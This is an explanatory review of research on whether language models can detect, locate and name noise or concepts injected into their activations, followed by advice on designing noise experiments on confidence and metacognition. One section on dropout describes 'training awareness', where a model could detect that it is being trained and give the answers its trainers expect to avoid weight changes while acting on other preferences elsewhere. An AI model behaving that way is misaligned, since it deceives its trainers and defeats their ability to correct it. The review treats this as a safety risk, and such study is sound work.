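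The lower limits for Gaussian noise differ 140-fold between Mistral and Seed, and the upper limits almost 70-fold, probably because the models' activations differ in scale. Using the same amount of noise for every model would therefore be a poor way to compare them. Seed still answers the easy questions at its upper limit for dropout, where 86% of the affected values in the sentence are zero. This may be because the noise was not applied to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word.

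"Harmless" here means harmless for very easy questions. The same noise might cause many errors on questions that the model can only just answer.

### Locating the noise

With a strong enough perturbation, every model located the right sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Most models still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long. The models did not need a warning at the start of the prompt that perturbations would follow. Perturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all of them. Olmo scored below 50% with weak perturbations because it often answered "neither", so the researchers calculated its limits by comparing only the options A and B.

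Within the chosen range, every model got at least 95% of the easy questions right. A model that chose the perturbed sentence whatever the question would have got only half of them right, since that sentence is the correct answer half of the time.

This control rules out a strong attraction to the perturbed sentence but not a weak one. Suppose the correct answer to an easy question has a logit 8 higher than the other option, and the perturbation adds 2 to the logit of the affected sentence. The model still chooses the correct answer every time. But if the model can't tell which sentence was perturbed, the two logits start out equal, and adding 2 makes it choose the perturbed sentence, which is the right answer, on every trial. A better control would be a question without a correct answer, such as which of the two sentences the experimenter likes more. The paper used such questions as controls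 for detecting a perturbation but not for locating it.

The models were not just choosing the less probable copy of the sentence, though they might still use probability in some less direct way. Fornasiere and colleagues calculated the probability that each model gave to the words in each copy. The second copy was far more probable than the first even when perturbed, because the model had just read the same words. In most models, perturbing the second copy also made it more probable. The researchers suggest that a model may track how far its activations are from their usual values at that layer and token, but they leave the question open.

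### Detecting it without a comparison

On the detection task, no model answered "yes" to more than 12.6% of unperturbed sentences. At the strongest perturbations, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time under dropout and at least 95.9% under Gaussian noise. A model with exactly these rates would have a sensitivity (d') of 1.6 for dropout and 2.9 for noise. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse. In the other five models, the share of "yes" answers rose along an S-shaped curve with perturbation strength.

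To test for a general bias towards "yes", the researchers perturbed a sentence and asked the models unrelated questions. When the correct answer was "no", such as when asked if an English sentence was in French, no model's "yes" rate exceeded 17.1%, and six of the eight stayed at or below 6.4%. When the prompt did not contain the answer, such as how a coin had landed, the "yes" rate mostly reflected each model's default, so a general bias does not explain the rising curves.

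These controls used a neutral prompt that did not mention perturbations, so they could not detect a bias that appears only when the prompt is about perturbations. Experiments with injected concepts have found such a bias. Asking whether someone had perturbed a different model would be a closer control.

### Naming the noise

The naming task was much harder. Most models scored above chance overall, but their accuracy often fell as the perturbation became stronger. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved as strength increased for both perturbations.

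Qwen3-32B's results show how small this improvement can be. The model had a strong preference for the word "dropout".

| | Weakest perturbation | Strongest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Says "dropout" when it was dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Says "noise" when it was noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Average of the two | 50.1% | 56.8% |

The model had almost no initial preference between the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", and it correctly chose "jitter" for up to 86.7% of the noisy sentences. The researchers also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", on both Qwen models, and none produced the same double rise. If the rise occurred only because each perturbation happened to make one word more likely, some of the 50 pairs should probably have shown it too.

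Most models could learn from examples to tell the two perturbations apart, and three reached an average accuracy above 75%. Llama3.1-8B stayed at chance, and so did Olmo3.1-32B on average. A model could get some trials right just by learning that one perturbation was stronger than the other. But with one pair of examples, Qwen3-32B was right at least 60% of the time when both perturbations were strong, so a difference in strength can't fully explain the results.

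When the examples had the wrong labels, the two Qwen models still learned, but less well. Swapping the meaningless labels X and Y made much less difference to Qwen3-32B, which suggests that the model already connected the perturbations with the right words to some extent. It is unclear how, because according to their technical reports, none of the eight models was trained with either perturbation.

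### A possible sign of being in training

Developers sometimes use dropout in training and turn it off afterwards. A model that recognized dropout could in principle infer that it was in training, whatever the prompt said. Fornasiere and colleagues call this training awareness and consider it a safety risk. The model could give the answer its trainers expected when it detected dropout, to avoid a change to its weights, and give a different answer that it preferred at other times.

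A model would only need to tell dropout from no perturbation to exploit this signal, so the detection results are more relevant here than the naming results. Most models did fairly well on detection. But they were answering explicit questions about the perturbation, and no model changed its behaviour because of it. The risk also depends on dropout being active while the model produces the answers that training rewards. Many recent language models don't use dropout at all, though Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 does. An earlier version of the paper, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, adds that developers could remove this signal relatively easily, unlike the many other differences between tests and real use. An obvious next experiment is to test models trained with dropout.

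### Injected concepts

The noise experiments are a variation on concept injection, a method from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To inject the concept "bread", researchers steer a model with the difference between its activations for a prompt about bread and its average activations for other words. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested.

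Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because adding a "bread" direction makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question. An injection can also make the answer "yes" more likely in the same way. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and asked it either about the injection or about facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. One strong injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for questions about the injection and by 3.22 for factual questions. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 settings, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards "yes".

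The same model could still identify which of ten sentences contained the injection, with up to 88% accuracy, and which of two injections was stronger, with up to 83%. A bias towards "yes" can't produce these results, though both held only for injections in early layers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports that models with as few as 2 billion parameters score well above chance and that training improves the ability.

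In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original experiment on two very large models with 821 concepts. At the best layer of Qwen3-235B, the model detected 53.9% of injections, with no false detections in 30 control trials, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" about 75% of the time. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. At some layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say "yes" when asked about injections into another model, and even at one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt it had hands. The evidence for detection is that, at other layers, Qwen said "yes" more often when asked about injections into itself.

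*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models can access the content of an injected concept. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false detections. When it guessed which of nine concepts had been injected, its guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, compared with 3.17 for perfect guesses. Lederman and Mahowald object that this design can't distinguish recognizing a concept from merely being more likely to say it.

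Random noise avoids this problem because it doesn't stand for any word, so it tests only the part of the ability that Lederman and Mahowald accept. But in some experiments, models did not respond to random perturbations. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a vector at one of ten tokens in three smaller models. The models located concepts 44% to 66% of the time on average, but they located random vectors of the same size less often than chance. Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer, strength and concepts to make concept injection work well. They also disturbed only one token in one layer, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence in every layer.

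A third experiment suggests that this difference in dose matters. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) added a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector to one of nine sentences, at the first layer of Olmo 3 32B. Half of the vectors represented concepts and half were random. The model chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time, so it must have located at least 79% of the random vectors. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when the vector was added at a later layer.

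### When the ability appears

Olmo's developers publish versions of the model from every stage of training. In the noise experiments, the base model, trained only to predict text, could already locate the perturbed sentence, and every later version did so more than 95% of the time. In the first stage of the base model's training, accuracy stayed near chance until close to the end. The model could answer the easy comprehension questions well before then, so the late rise in accuracy was not just a result of learning to answer questions with two options.

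With concept injection, by contrast, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no real detection in the base version of Olmo or after fine-tuning on example answers. Detection appeared only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the test used a yes-or-no question, and the base model couldn't answer that kind of question about noise either, saying "yes" at the chance rate with or without a perturbation. After fine-tuning on example answers, it said "yes" more often as the noise grew stronger.

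DPO then made Olmo say "yes" less often, both to noise and to questions with no correct answer, such as the coin question. The researchers therefore conclude that DPO made the model more reluctant to say "yes" when unsure, without making it less sensitive. Other models may instead say "yes" less often because they were trained to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B, detection of concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false detections rose from 0% to 7.3%.

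Olmo could therefore locate noise very well and still rarely report it. Zou and colleagues found a possible reason in other models, where different attention heads handled reporting a change and locating it. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the gate heads suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the location.

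The activations contain information about which sentence was altered much earlier in training than the model can report it. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a tiny part of the total, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). The probe even reached 37.2% on a network with random weights, so a trace of the disturbance is present before training, and training only has to produce a way to turn it into an answer.

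### Privileged access

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The lightweight definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) does not require a model to have such an advantage over outsiders.

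The two groups disagreed over whether a model can report its own sampling temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) states that Song and colleagues showed that the reports followed the style of the text. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and another model reading the same text could estimate the temperature equally well.

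The noise experiments meet this requirement more easily because the text is the same with and without noise, so an outside reader can't use it to tell whether noise was added. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the report must also come from a representation of the model's own states, not a direct reaction to them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation exceeds a threshold would detect many perturbations without monitoring anything.

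Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting injections specifically by adding trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. They still couldn't distinguish manipulated prompts from injections when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option. Their success in the original task may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Fornasiere and colleagues did not include an equivalent test, such as unperturbed sentences with scrambled words, so their detection results are open to the same interpretation. The naming results are harder to explain this way, at least for the two Qwen models.

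A related dispute is whether models can monitor their beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models questions together with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly the correct and false answers were each present in the activations. After seeing 30 examples, the models had to classify this strength as low, medium or high. Their accuracy was 34% to 54%, compared with 33% for chance.

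Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and the classifiers matched or outperformed the models. The models may therefore have used information about the names rather than their own current state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected the false answer into Gemma's activations, and the share of "high" ratings for it rose from 17% to 47%. The ratings therefore depend on the activations, but a judgment about the names themselves would also depend on them.

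Other results from 2026 also differ. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond, though this varies between models and tasks. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their activations rather than report on them. Models repeated a fixed sentence 50 times and received a score that depended on their activations, without being told how. The activations or the models' ratings of the sentence shifted in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 tests, but all the effects were small.

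### Noticing noise and knowing that an answer is wrong

Detecting a perturbation is different from detecting an error. Within the range of harmless noise, most models often reported a perturbation while answering at least 95% of the easy questions correctly, so a model that concluded from the noise that its answer was wrong would usually have been mistaken. A model can also give a confident wrong answer in an ordinary run, where there is no perturbation to detect.

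Training a model to detect a disturbance doesn't necessarily protect its answers. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concepts, and the best detected 95.5% of them with no false detections. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers on trivia questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than before the training, and Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because, before the training, the models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the intended answer. The training had also damaged Gemma's general abilities. Rivera and Africa tested detection and resistance separately, so they did not check whether the models would have reported the steering on the questions they got wrong, and they did not measure confidence.

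An experiment could record all of these in the same runs. It would use questions that a model gets right about 80% of the time, and add noise to the question at several strengths, from zero to beyond the upper limit. After the model answers, the experimenter would make two copies of the conversation with the same noise, then ask for a confidence rating in one and whether a perturbation was applied in the other, so that neither reply could influence the other. Questions with odd wording but no noise would test whether the model reacts to anything unusual. A second version could add the noise at the newline after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues found signs of stored confidence.

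The analysis should look at each noise strength separately. Suppose a model's reports of noise have nothing to do with whether a particular answer is right, and it answers 100 questions without noise and 100 with strong noise:

| | Right answers | "Yes, perturbed" | Wrong answers | "Yes, perturbed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Strong noise | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
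| Both together | 130 | 53 (41%) | 70 | 47 (67%) |

In each condition, the model says "yes" equally often after right and wrong answers, so "yes" predicts errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Pooling the conditions raises the AUROC to 0.63, but only because noise makes both errors and "yes" more common. The model would have useful information about whether it was perturbed, but none about which of its answers within a condition were wrong.

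If accuracy fell to 50% and the model reported the noise, but its average confidence stayed at 90%, it would have detected the noise while remaining badly overconfident. If confidence fell equally for right and wrong answers, calibration could improve while the type-2 AUROC stayed the same. The most interesting result would be a larger fall in confidence for answers that the noise changed from right to wrong, which the experimenter can identify by comparison with the runs without noise. The model was probably less confident in those answers to begin with, so they should be compared with answers that had the same confidence before the noise.

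*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that some of the attention heads that help a model report artificial changes also help it report ordinary internal signals. This gives some reason to expect a connection with confidence signals, but whether the overlap extends to them is unknown.

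## Designing a perturbation experiment and interpreting its result

When a test mixes easy and hard questions, as most tests of trained networks do, noise can seem to improve a network's confidence signal without changing any of its confidence values.

### A false improvement

Suppose a network answers 100 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 55% accuracy. Its confidence is 0.95 on every easy question and 0.55 on every hard one, so confidence separates the two groups but not the right and wrong answers within each group. Noise then lowers accuracy on the hard questions to 25% and changes nothing else. The table counts all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied.

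| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Points per pair | Pairs without noise | Points | Pairs with noise | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 1 | 95 × 45 = 4,275 | 4,275 | 95 × 75 = 7,125 | 7,125 |
| Easy | Easy | ½ | 95 × 5 = 475 | 237.5 | 95 × 5 = 475 | 237.5 |
| Hard | Hard | ½ | 55 × 45 = 2,475 | 1,237.5 | 25 × 75 = 1,875 | 937.5 |
| Hard | Easy | 0 | 55 × 5 = 275 | 0 | 25 × 5 = 125 | 0 |
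| Total | | | 7,500 | 5,750 | 9,600 | 8,300 |

The type-2 AUROC is 5,750/7,500 = 0.77 without noise and 8,300/9,600 = 0.86 with it. It rises because easy questions now account for 79% of the right answers instead of 63%, and hard questions account for 94% of the wrong answers instead of 90%. Calibration gets worse. The network is still 55% confident on hard questions but now gets only 25% of them right, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.5 with and without noise.

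Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Their within-question AUROC compares the certainty of right and wrong responses to the same question, then averages over questions. Their cross-question measure is the chance that, of two questions, the one with higher average certainty also has higher accuracy. They calculated certainty from token probabilities for five models on mathematics and science questions. Every model scored higher on the cross-question measure than on the within-question one, where GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance.

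A well-calibrated confidence measure can still be poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four confidence measures across nine models. A yes-or-no rating had the lowest calibration error after temperature scaling (0.005), but it favoured the right answer in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability that the model gave to the positive rating favoured the right answer in 62.3% of pairs.

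Other signals do better. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for verbal ratings with difficulty held constant, averaged across nine benchmarks and four models. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe's AUROC within questions was well above chance but always below its overall AUROC. Difficulty therefore accounts for part of what these signals predict, and the share varies too much to guess.

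Dispersion has the same problem. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) changed the layout or order of questions without changing their meaning. The instability of models' answers correlated moderately with how many models got the question wrong. An experimenter who finds that unstable answers are often wrong may therefore be measuring how hard the questions are.

### Mixed difficulty in human experiments

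Rahnev and Fleming measured this inflation by reanalysing an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, then rated their confidence. A staircase had varied the contrast to keep accuracy near 71%. For each person, they compared the trials at the most common contrast with all 500 trials. The two sets did not differ significantly in d', but with all contrasts included, type-2 AUROC was 0.034 higher and meta-d'/d' was 0.178 higher. The inflation was larger for people whose contrast had varied more. Random subsets of equal size gave similar results, so the larger number of trials did not cause the inflation.

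They also describe an extreme case in which half of the trials show nothing and the other half are trivially easy, so accuracy is 75%. A confidence signal that only distinguishes visible from invisible stimuli is high on 100 of every 150 right answers and on no wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Everyone would score about the same, however well they could judge their own answers. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one difficulty level or, failing that, analysing each level separately and averaging the results.

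### Does meta-d'/d' remove the problem?

Researchers often use meta-d'/d' to correct for differences in first-order performance, but it doesn't correct for mixed difficulty. The example above has no d', because 25% accuracy on the hard questions would be below chance with two options. In a two-choice version, noise could lower accuracy on the hard questions from 75% to 55% and leave it at 95% on the easy ones. Confidence again depends only on whether a question is easy or hard. The results below assume that both options are equally common and that the network has no preference between them.

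| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| d' | 2.07 | 1.35 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Meta-d' | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Meta-d'/d' | 0.83 | 1.82 |

The false improvement looks larger in the ratio than in the AUROC. The ratio more than doubles, to well above 1, the value for an ideal observer at a single difficulty level. Confidence is constant within each group, so within a group it contains no information about which answers are right.

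The ratio meta-d'/d' works much better when difficulty is constant within each condition. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing human data. From the hardest to the easiest condition, the type-2 AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while meta-d'/d' fell by only 0.18. The ratio therefore slightly overcorrects. Most of the 17 measures apply only to two-choice tasks.

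Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, also found that the ratio fell by 0.08 for each unit increase in d' in a large collection of confidence experiments. In simulations with moderate, constant metacognitive noise, the ratio was near zero when d' was near zero, rose steeply as d' increased, and then declined slightly once d' exceeded about 2. Adding noise to a network's evidence would lower its d', so its metacognitive efficiency could appear to rise slightly and then fall steeply, even though the step from evidence to confidence had not changed.

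The ratio can also take extreme values when d' is not close to zero. Guggenmos found that among people with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative ratio and 4% had a ratio above 1.5. For a noise experiment, the AUROC at each difficulty level, plotted against accuracy, is probably a better main result. The ratio can supplement it where the task allows.

### Noise in the answer pathway, the confidence pathway, both or neither

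The following design is a proposal based on problems in earlier experiments, not a published protocol or finding. It requires a network that computes its answer and confidence through partly separate pathways, such as a classifier with one output for the label and another for confidence. The experimenter adds noise after the pathways separate, in four conditions.

| Noise reaches | Answers | What the condition can reveal |
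|---|---|---|
| Neither pathway | Ordinary | The baseline |
| Answer pathway only | More errors | Whether an undisturbed confidence pathway notices the new errors |
| Confidence pathway only | Same as the baseline | How much the confidence signal suffers when accuracy can't change |
| Both pathways | Same as with answer noise only | Whether damage to the confidence pathway hides the new errors |

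Reusing the same random values across conditions keeps the answers identical wherever the table lists them as identical. Adding noise to the confidence pathway alone is the simplest case to interpret, because any change in the AUROC must then come from the confidence values. *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* provides a human precedent, in which magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex disrupted people's confidence but had no measurable effect on their visual discrimination.

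Adding noise only to the answer pathway can make error detection look better than it does without noise. Suppose the evidence for the right answer is 1, and noise of −1.5 in the answer pathway changes it to −0.5, so the network gives the wrong answer. If the confidence pathway still has the original value of 1, that value contradicts the answer, and confidence should be low. If the same noise reaches both pathways, the confidence pathway also has −0.5, which mildly supports the error. A higher AUROC for error detection with answer noise would therefore show that the confidence pathway has its own copy of the evidence. Running the network again without noise and comparing the answers could give the same benefit.

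A selective effect does not prove that the pathways are separate, since noise in a shared layer also produced a selective effect in the classifiers of Webb and colleagues. The experimenter therefore has to establish by other means how the pathways are connected.

Training data also affect how confident a network is under noise. When Webb and colleagues trained networks on images that differed in noise but not in contrast, the networks were less confident about images with high contrast and high noise than about images with low contrast and low noise. Networks trained on images that differed only in contrast were more confident about the high-contrast, high-noise images, by 0.27, about five times the gap after standard training. A network may therefore lower its confidence under noise because noise predicted errors during training. The experiment should include networks trained with and without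 variable noise.

In a language model, the pathways mostly separate in time, because the model answers first and rates its confidence afterwards. The four conditions could work as follows:

1. Have the model answer each question once without noise and once with noise, and save both answers as text.
2. Start again with clean activations, show the model the question and one of the saved answers, and ask for a rating. With the noisy answer, this is the condition with noise in the answer pathway only.
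3. Repeat the second step with noise that starts after the answer. This adds noise to the confidence pathway.

Starting again is necessary because a language model reuses the activations of earlier tokens for later ones, so noise added during the answer would otherwise also affect the rating. However, the model then rates the answer by reading it, and may lose information that was available only while it was writing.

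Noise can also enter the confidence pathway at different stages. Guggenmos and Wyart model noise in the readout of the evidence behind a decision or, alternatively, in the reporting of a confidence rating. Meta-d' can't distinguish causes of this kind. Fleming and Lau point out that extra noise in the evidence for confidence lowers meta-d' in the same way as trial-to-trial shifts in confidence thresholds. In a network, the experimenter can choose where to add noise and compare the stages directly.

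### One question under many noise draws

The most informative test runs the network on the same question many times, for example 200, with fresh noise of the same strength each time. The experimenter chooses a strength at which some answers are right and others wrong. Because the question is the same in every run, its difficulty can't explain any difference in confidence between runs.

Suppose 140 answers are right and 60 are wrong. If confidence is high on 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the AUROC for this question is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.04. Averaging over many questions gives a precise result. The network from the first example would score 0.5 on every question, even if its overall AUROC was high. This method has to exclude questions that the network always gets right or always gets wrong, so the result applies only to questions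 where the noise can produce both right and wrong answers.

Something similar happens in people without injected noise. In *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, 24 people judged the direction of moving dots, with difficulty held constant at each person's threshold. They were right 75% of the time, but their confidence still varied from trial to trial.

A good score on the repeated-question test would rule out difficulty as the explanation, but three other explanations would remain.

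The confidence rating may only reflect the evidence behind the answer. Suppose the evidence on one question varies across runs with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the decision boundary is at 0. The network is then right on 84% of the runs. The evidence is on average 1.29 from the boundary when the answer is right, but only 0.53 from it when the answer is wrong. Confidence equal to this distance predicts whether the answer is right with an AUROC of 0.80, even if the network does not evaluate its answer separately. The experimenter could test for a separate evaluation by checking whether the confidence rating still predicts errors among runs with equal token probabilities.

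Confidence may also fall because the network detects a disturbance. The total size of the noise is unlikely to indicate which answers are wrong, because it hardly varies. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the length of a Gaussian noise vector typically varies by only about 1% between draws. But some draws change later layers much more than others, so the experimenter should compare right and wrong runs in which the noise changed the last layer by the same amount.

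The wrong answers may be recognizable from their text. One way to test this is to have a copy of the network without noise rate the same answers. If its ratings separate right from wrong as well as the noisy network's do, the useful information was probably in the text rather than in what happened during the noisy run.

### Noise strength and comparison conditions

A single noise strength may be too weak or too strong to be informative. Dose-response curves for the confidence signal and the answers show whether the signal fails at a lower noise strength than the answers do, provided that both curves come from the same runs.

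In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied DiffuCoder, a language model that writes programs by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. Noise made a linear probe worse at separating working from failing programs for the same problem, while the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable. These results don't establish that the confidence signal is more fragile than the answers, because the two measurements cover different ranges of noise. The noise also entered the layer that the probe was reading, so it disturbed the probe directly, while later layers could reduce its effect on the programs.

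Noise strength should be set relative to the size of the activations, because the range of harmless noise strengths differs greatly between models. Miglani and colleagues scaled their noise to the average length of the activation vectors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 activations has a length of about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. That is 10% of the length of an activation vector of length 6.4, but only 1% for one of length 64. Activation size can also change from layer to layer, so the same standard deviation may disturb an early layer strongly and a later layer weakly.

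The experiment needs a separate control for accuracy. An ideal observer with 84% accuracy at a single difficulty level has a type-2 AUROC of 0.80. If noise lowers its accuracy to 69%, its AUROC falls to 0.66, even though it still uses all of its evidence for confidence. A fall of this size is therefore not evidence of specific damage to the confidence signal. The experimenter should compare the noisy runs with noise-free runs on questions hard enough to lower accuracy to 69% as well. Each set of runs should use a single difficulty level.

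Comparing the noise with other disturbances of equal size can show whether its effect depends on randomness, direction or location. These could include a constant shift, activations from another question, or the same noise in a part of the network that should not affect confidence. In a separate experiment, Miglani and colleagues pushed DiffuCoder's activations in the direction that a probe associated with failing programs, and the share of working programs fell from 43.3% to 29.8%. Ten random directions of the same length left the share at 42.9% on average, so the size of the push can't explain the drop. Pushing in the direction of working programs also lowered the share, to 38.8%, so pushing activations in a direction that predicts correctness doesn't necessarily improve it.

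The perturbed activations should also stay within their natural range. Otherwise, the confidence signal may disappear only because later layers can't process their input. Random noise is almost at right angles to the original activation vector, so noise that is 10% as long makes the vector only 0.5% longer, while noise of equal length makes it 41% longer. Many language models rescale activations to a standard length before using them. With noise of equal length, this rescaling would shrink the original signal to 71% of its normal size, so the noise would weaken the signal as well as add randomness.

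To check whether perturbed activations look natural, an experimenter can compare their lengths and the distances between them with those of activations from ordinary questions. A mismatch is a clear warning, though a match doesn't guarantee that the activations are natural in every respect. The neuron recordings in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* are a precedent for this kind of check.

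### Separate networks and fixed analysis choices

The unit of analysis should be an independently trained network, not a question. Testing one network on 10,000 questions can measure the effect of noise on that network very precisely, but another network with different starting weights may react differently. If the change in AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 between networks, the average change over 20 networks has a standard error of 0.05/√20 = 0.011. Testing only one network gives no estimate of the variation between networks. Webb and colleagues used 100 trained networks for this kind of comparison.

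Measuring how much a result depends on training requires separately trained models. Miglani and colleagues repeated their noise test with five random seeds in three of their models, which measures only how much the result depends on the noise. Most researchers can't train a large language model 20 times, but they can test several models from different developers and limit their conclusions to those models. Two sizes of the same model often share training data and methods, so they are not fully independent.

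Researchers should choose the layer, noise range, confidence measure and rules for excluding data before they see the results. Choosing the best layer afterwards inflates its score. For example, a probe with no real information at any of 30 layers has a true AUROC of 0.50 at each one. If the layers were independent and each measured AUROC had a standard error of 0.05, the highest of the 30 would average about 0.60. Real layers resemble each other, so the bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Miglani and colleagues picked their best layer using the same scores they reported, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing it on another would avoid the problem.

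Excluding trials can also distort the result. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), whose analysis plan was fixed in advance, reports that software failed to extract a usable response from 18.8% of correct trials but only 10.1% of incorrect ones. Dropping such trials makes a model look less accurate, and noise could widen the gap. The models' type-2 AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 depended on the 3% to 13% of ratings below the maximum. A noise experiment should therefore report the full distribution of ratings with any AUROC, because noise could change the score by altering only a few ratings.

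### How much a result can support

The table lists the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest, and each needs more evidence than the one before it. This ordering is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Conclusion | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| A score changed | A difference larger than the variation between repeated experiments |
| A confidence signal changed | The same result within questions, at matched accuracy and over a range of noise strengths |
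| The signal needs a certain component | More damage from noise there than from equal noise elsewhere, and recovery when the component is restored |
| The network monitors its errors | Confidence that falls on the runs with errors, and behaviour that makes good use of it |
| The network resembles a mind in this respect | The same pattern in people or animals, on tests that go beyond noise |

A change in a single score can mean very little. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a user tried to persuade a language model to change its answers, and the ECE of its verbal ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.38. The model was still underconfident by about 0.3, as it had been before. Its average confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10, while its accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44. In the same conversations, the ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for the ratings and fell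 from about 0.85 to 0.63 for the token probabilities. A fair summary would need to name the signal and the measure, not just say that "calibration improved" or "confidence got worse".

A change in a signal does not show where the signal comes from. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* estimates confidence from the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, but notes that the monkeys may not use this information. Adding noise to a component can test whether it is needed, but the network may have another way to produce the signal. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys showed their confidence by how long they were willing to wait for a reward. Normally, this waiting time was unrelated to how quickly they had responded. After the researchers disrupted a prefrontal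 area, the two became linked, and the monkeys' metacognitive scores fell but stayed above zero. The monkeys may have started to judge their confidence from their own speed instead. A network could likewise switch to response length or question difficulty, so the experimenter should check what the remaining confidence depends on.

To conclude that a network monitors its errors, an experimenter needs evidence that the network acts on an internal error or confidence signal and that doing so improves its performance. Suppose a network gets 70 of 100 questions right and may decline to answer 20. If it declines at random, its accuracy on the other 80 stays at about 70%. If 15 of the 20 declined answers would have been wrong, its accuracy on the other 80 rises to 65/80, or 81%. The experimenter could then add noise to the confidence pathway and adjust the threshold so that the network still declines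 20 questions. If accuracy on the other 80 falls back to 70%, the confidence signal was responsible for how well the network chose which questions to decline.

Even this result does not show whether the confidence is a first-order readout of the evidence or a second-order evaluation. *Metacognition* describes models of both kinds. Inactivating prefrontal areas in rodents and monkeys can impair metacognition without impairing performance. *Knowing Ourselves Together* suggests from this that some second-order computation could be involved, but adds that it may be automatic and learned from rewards.

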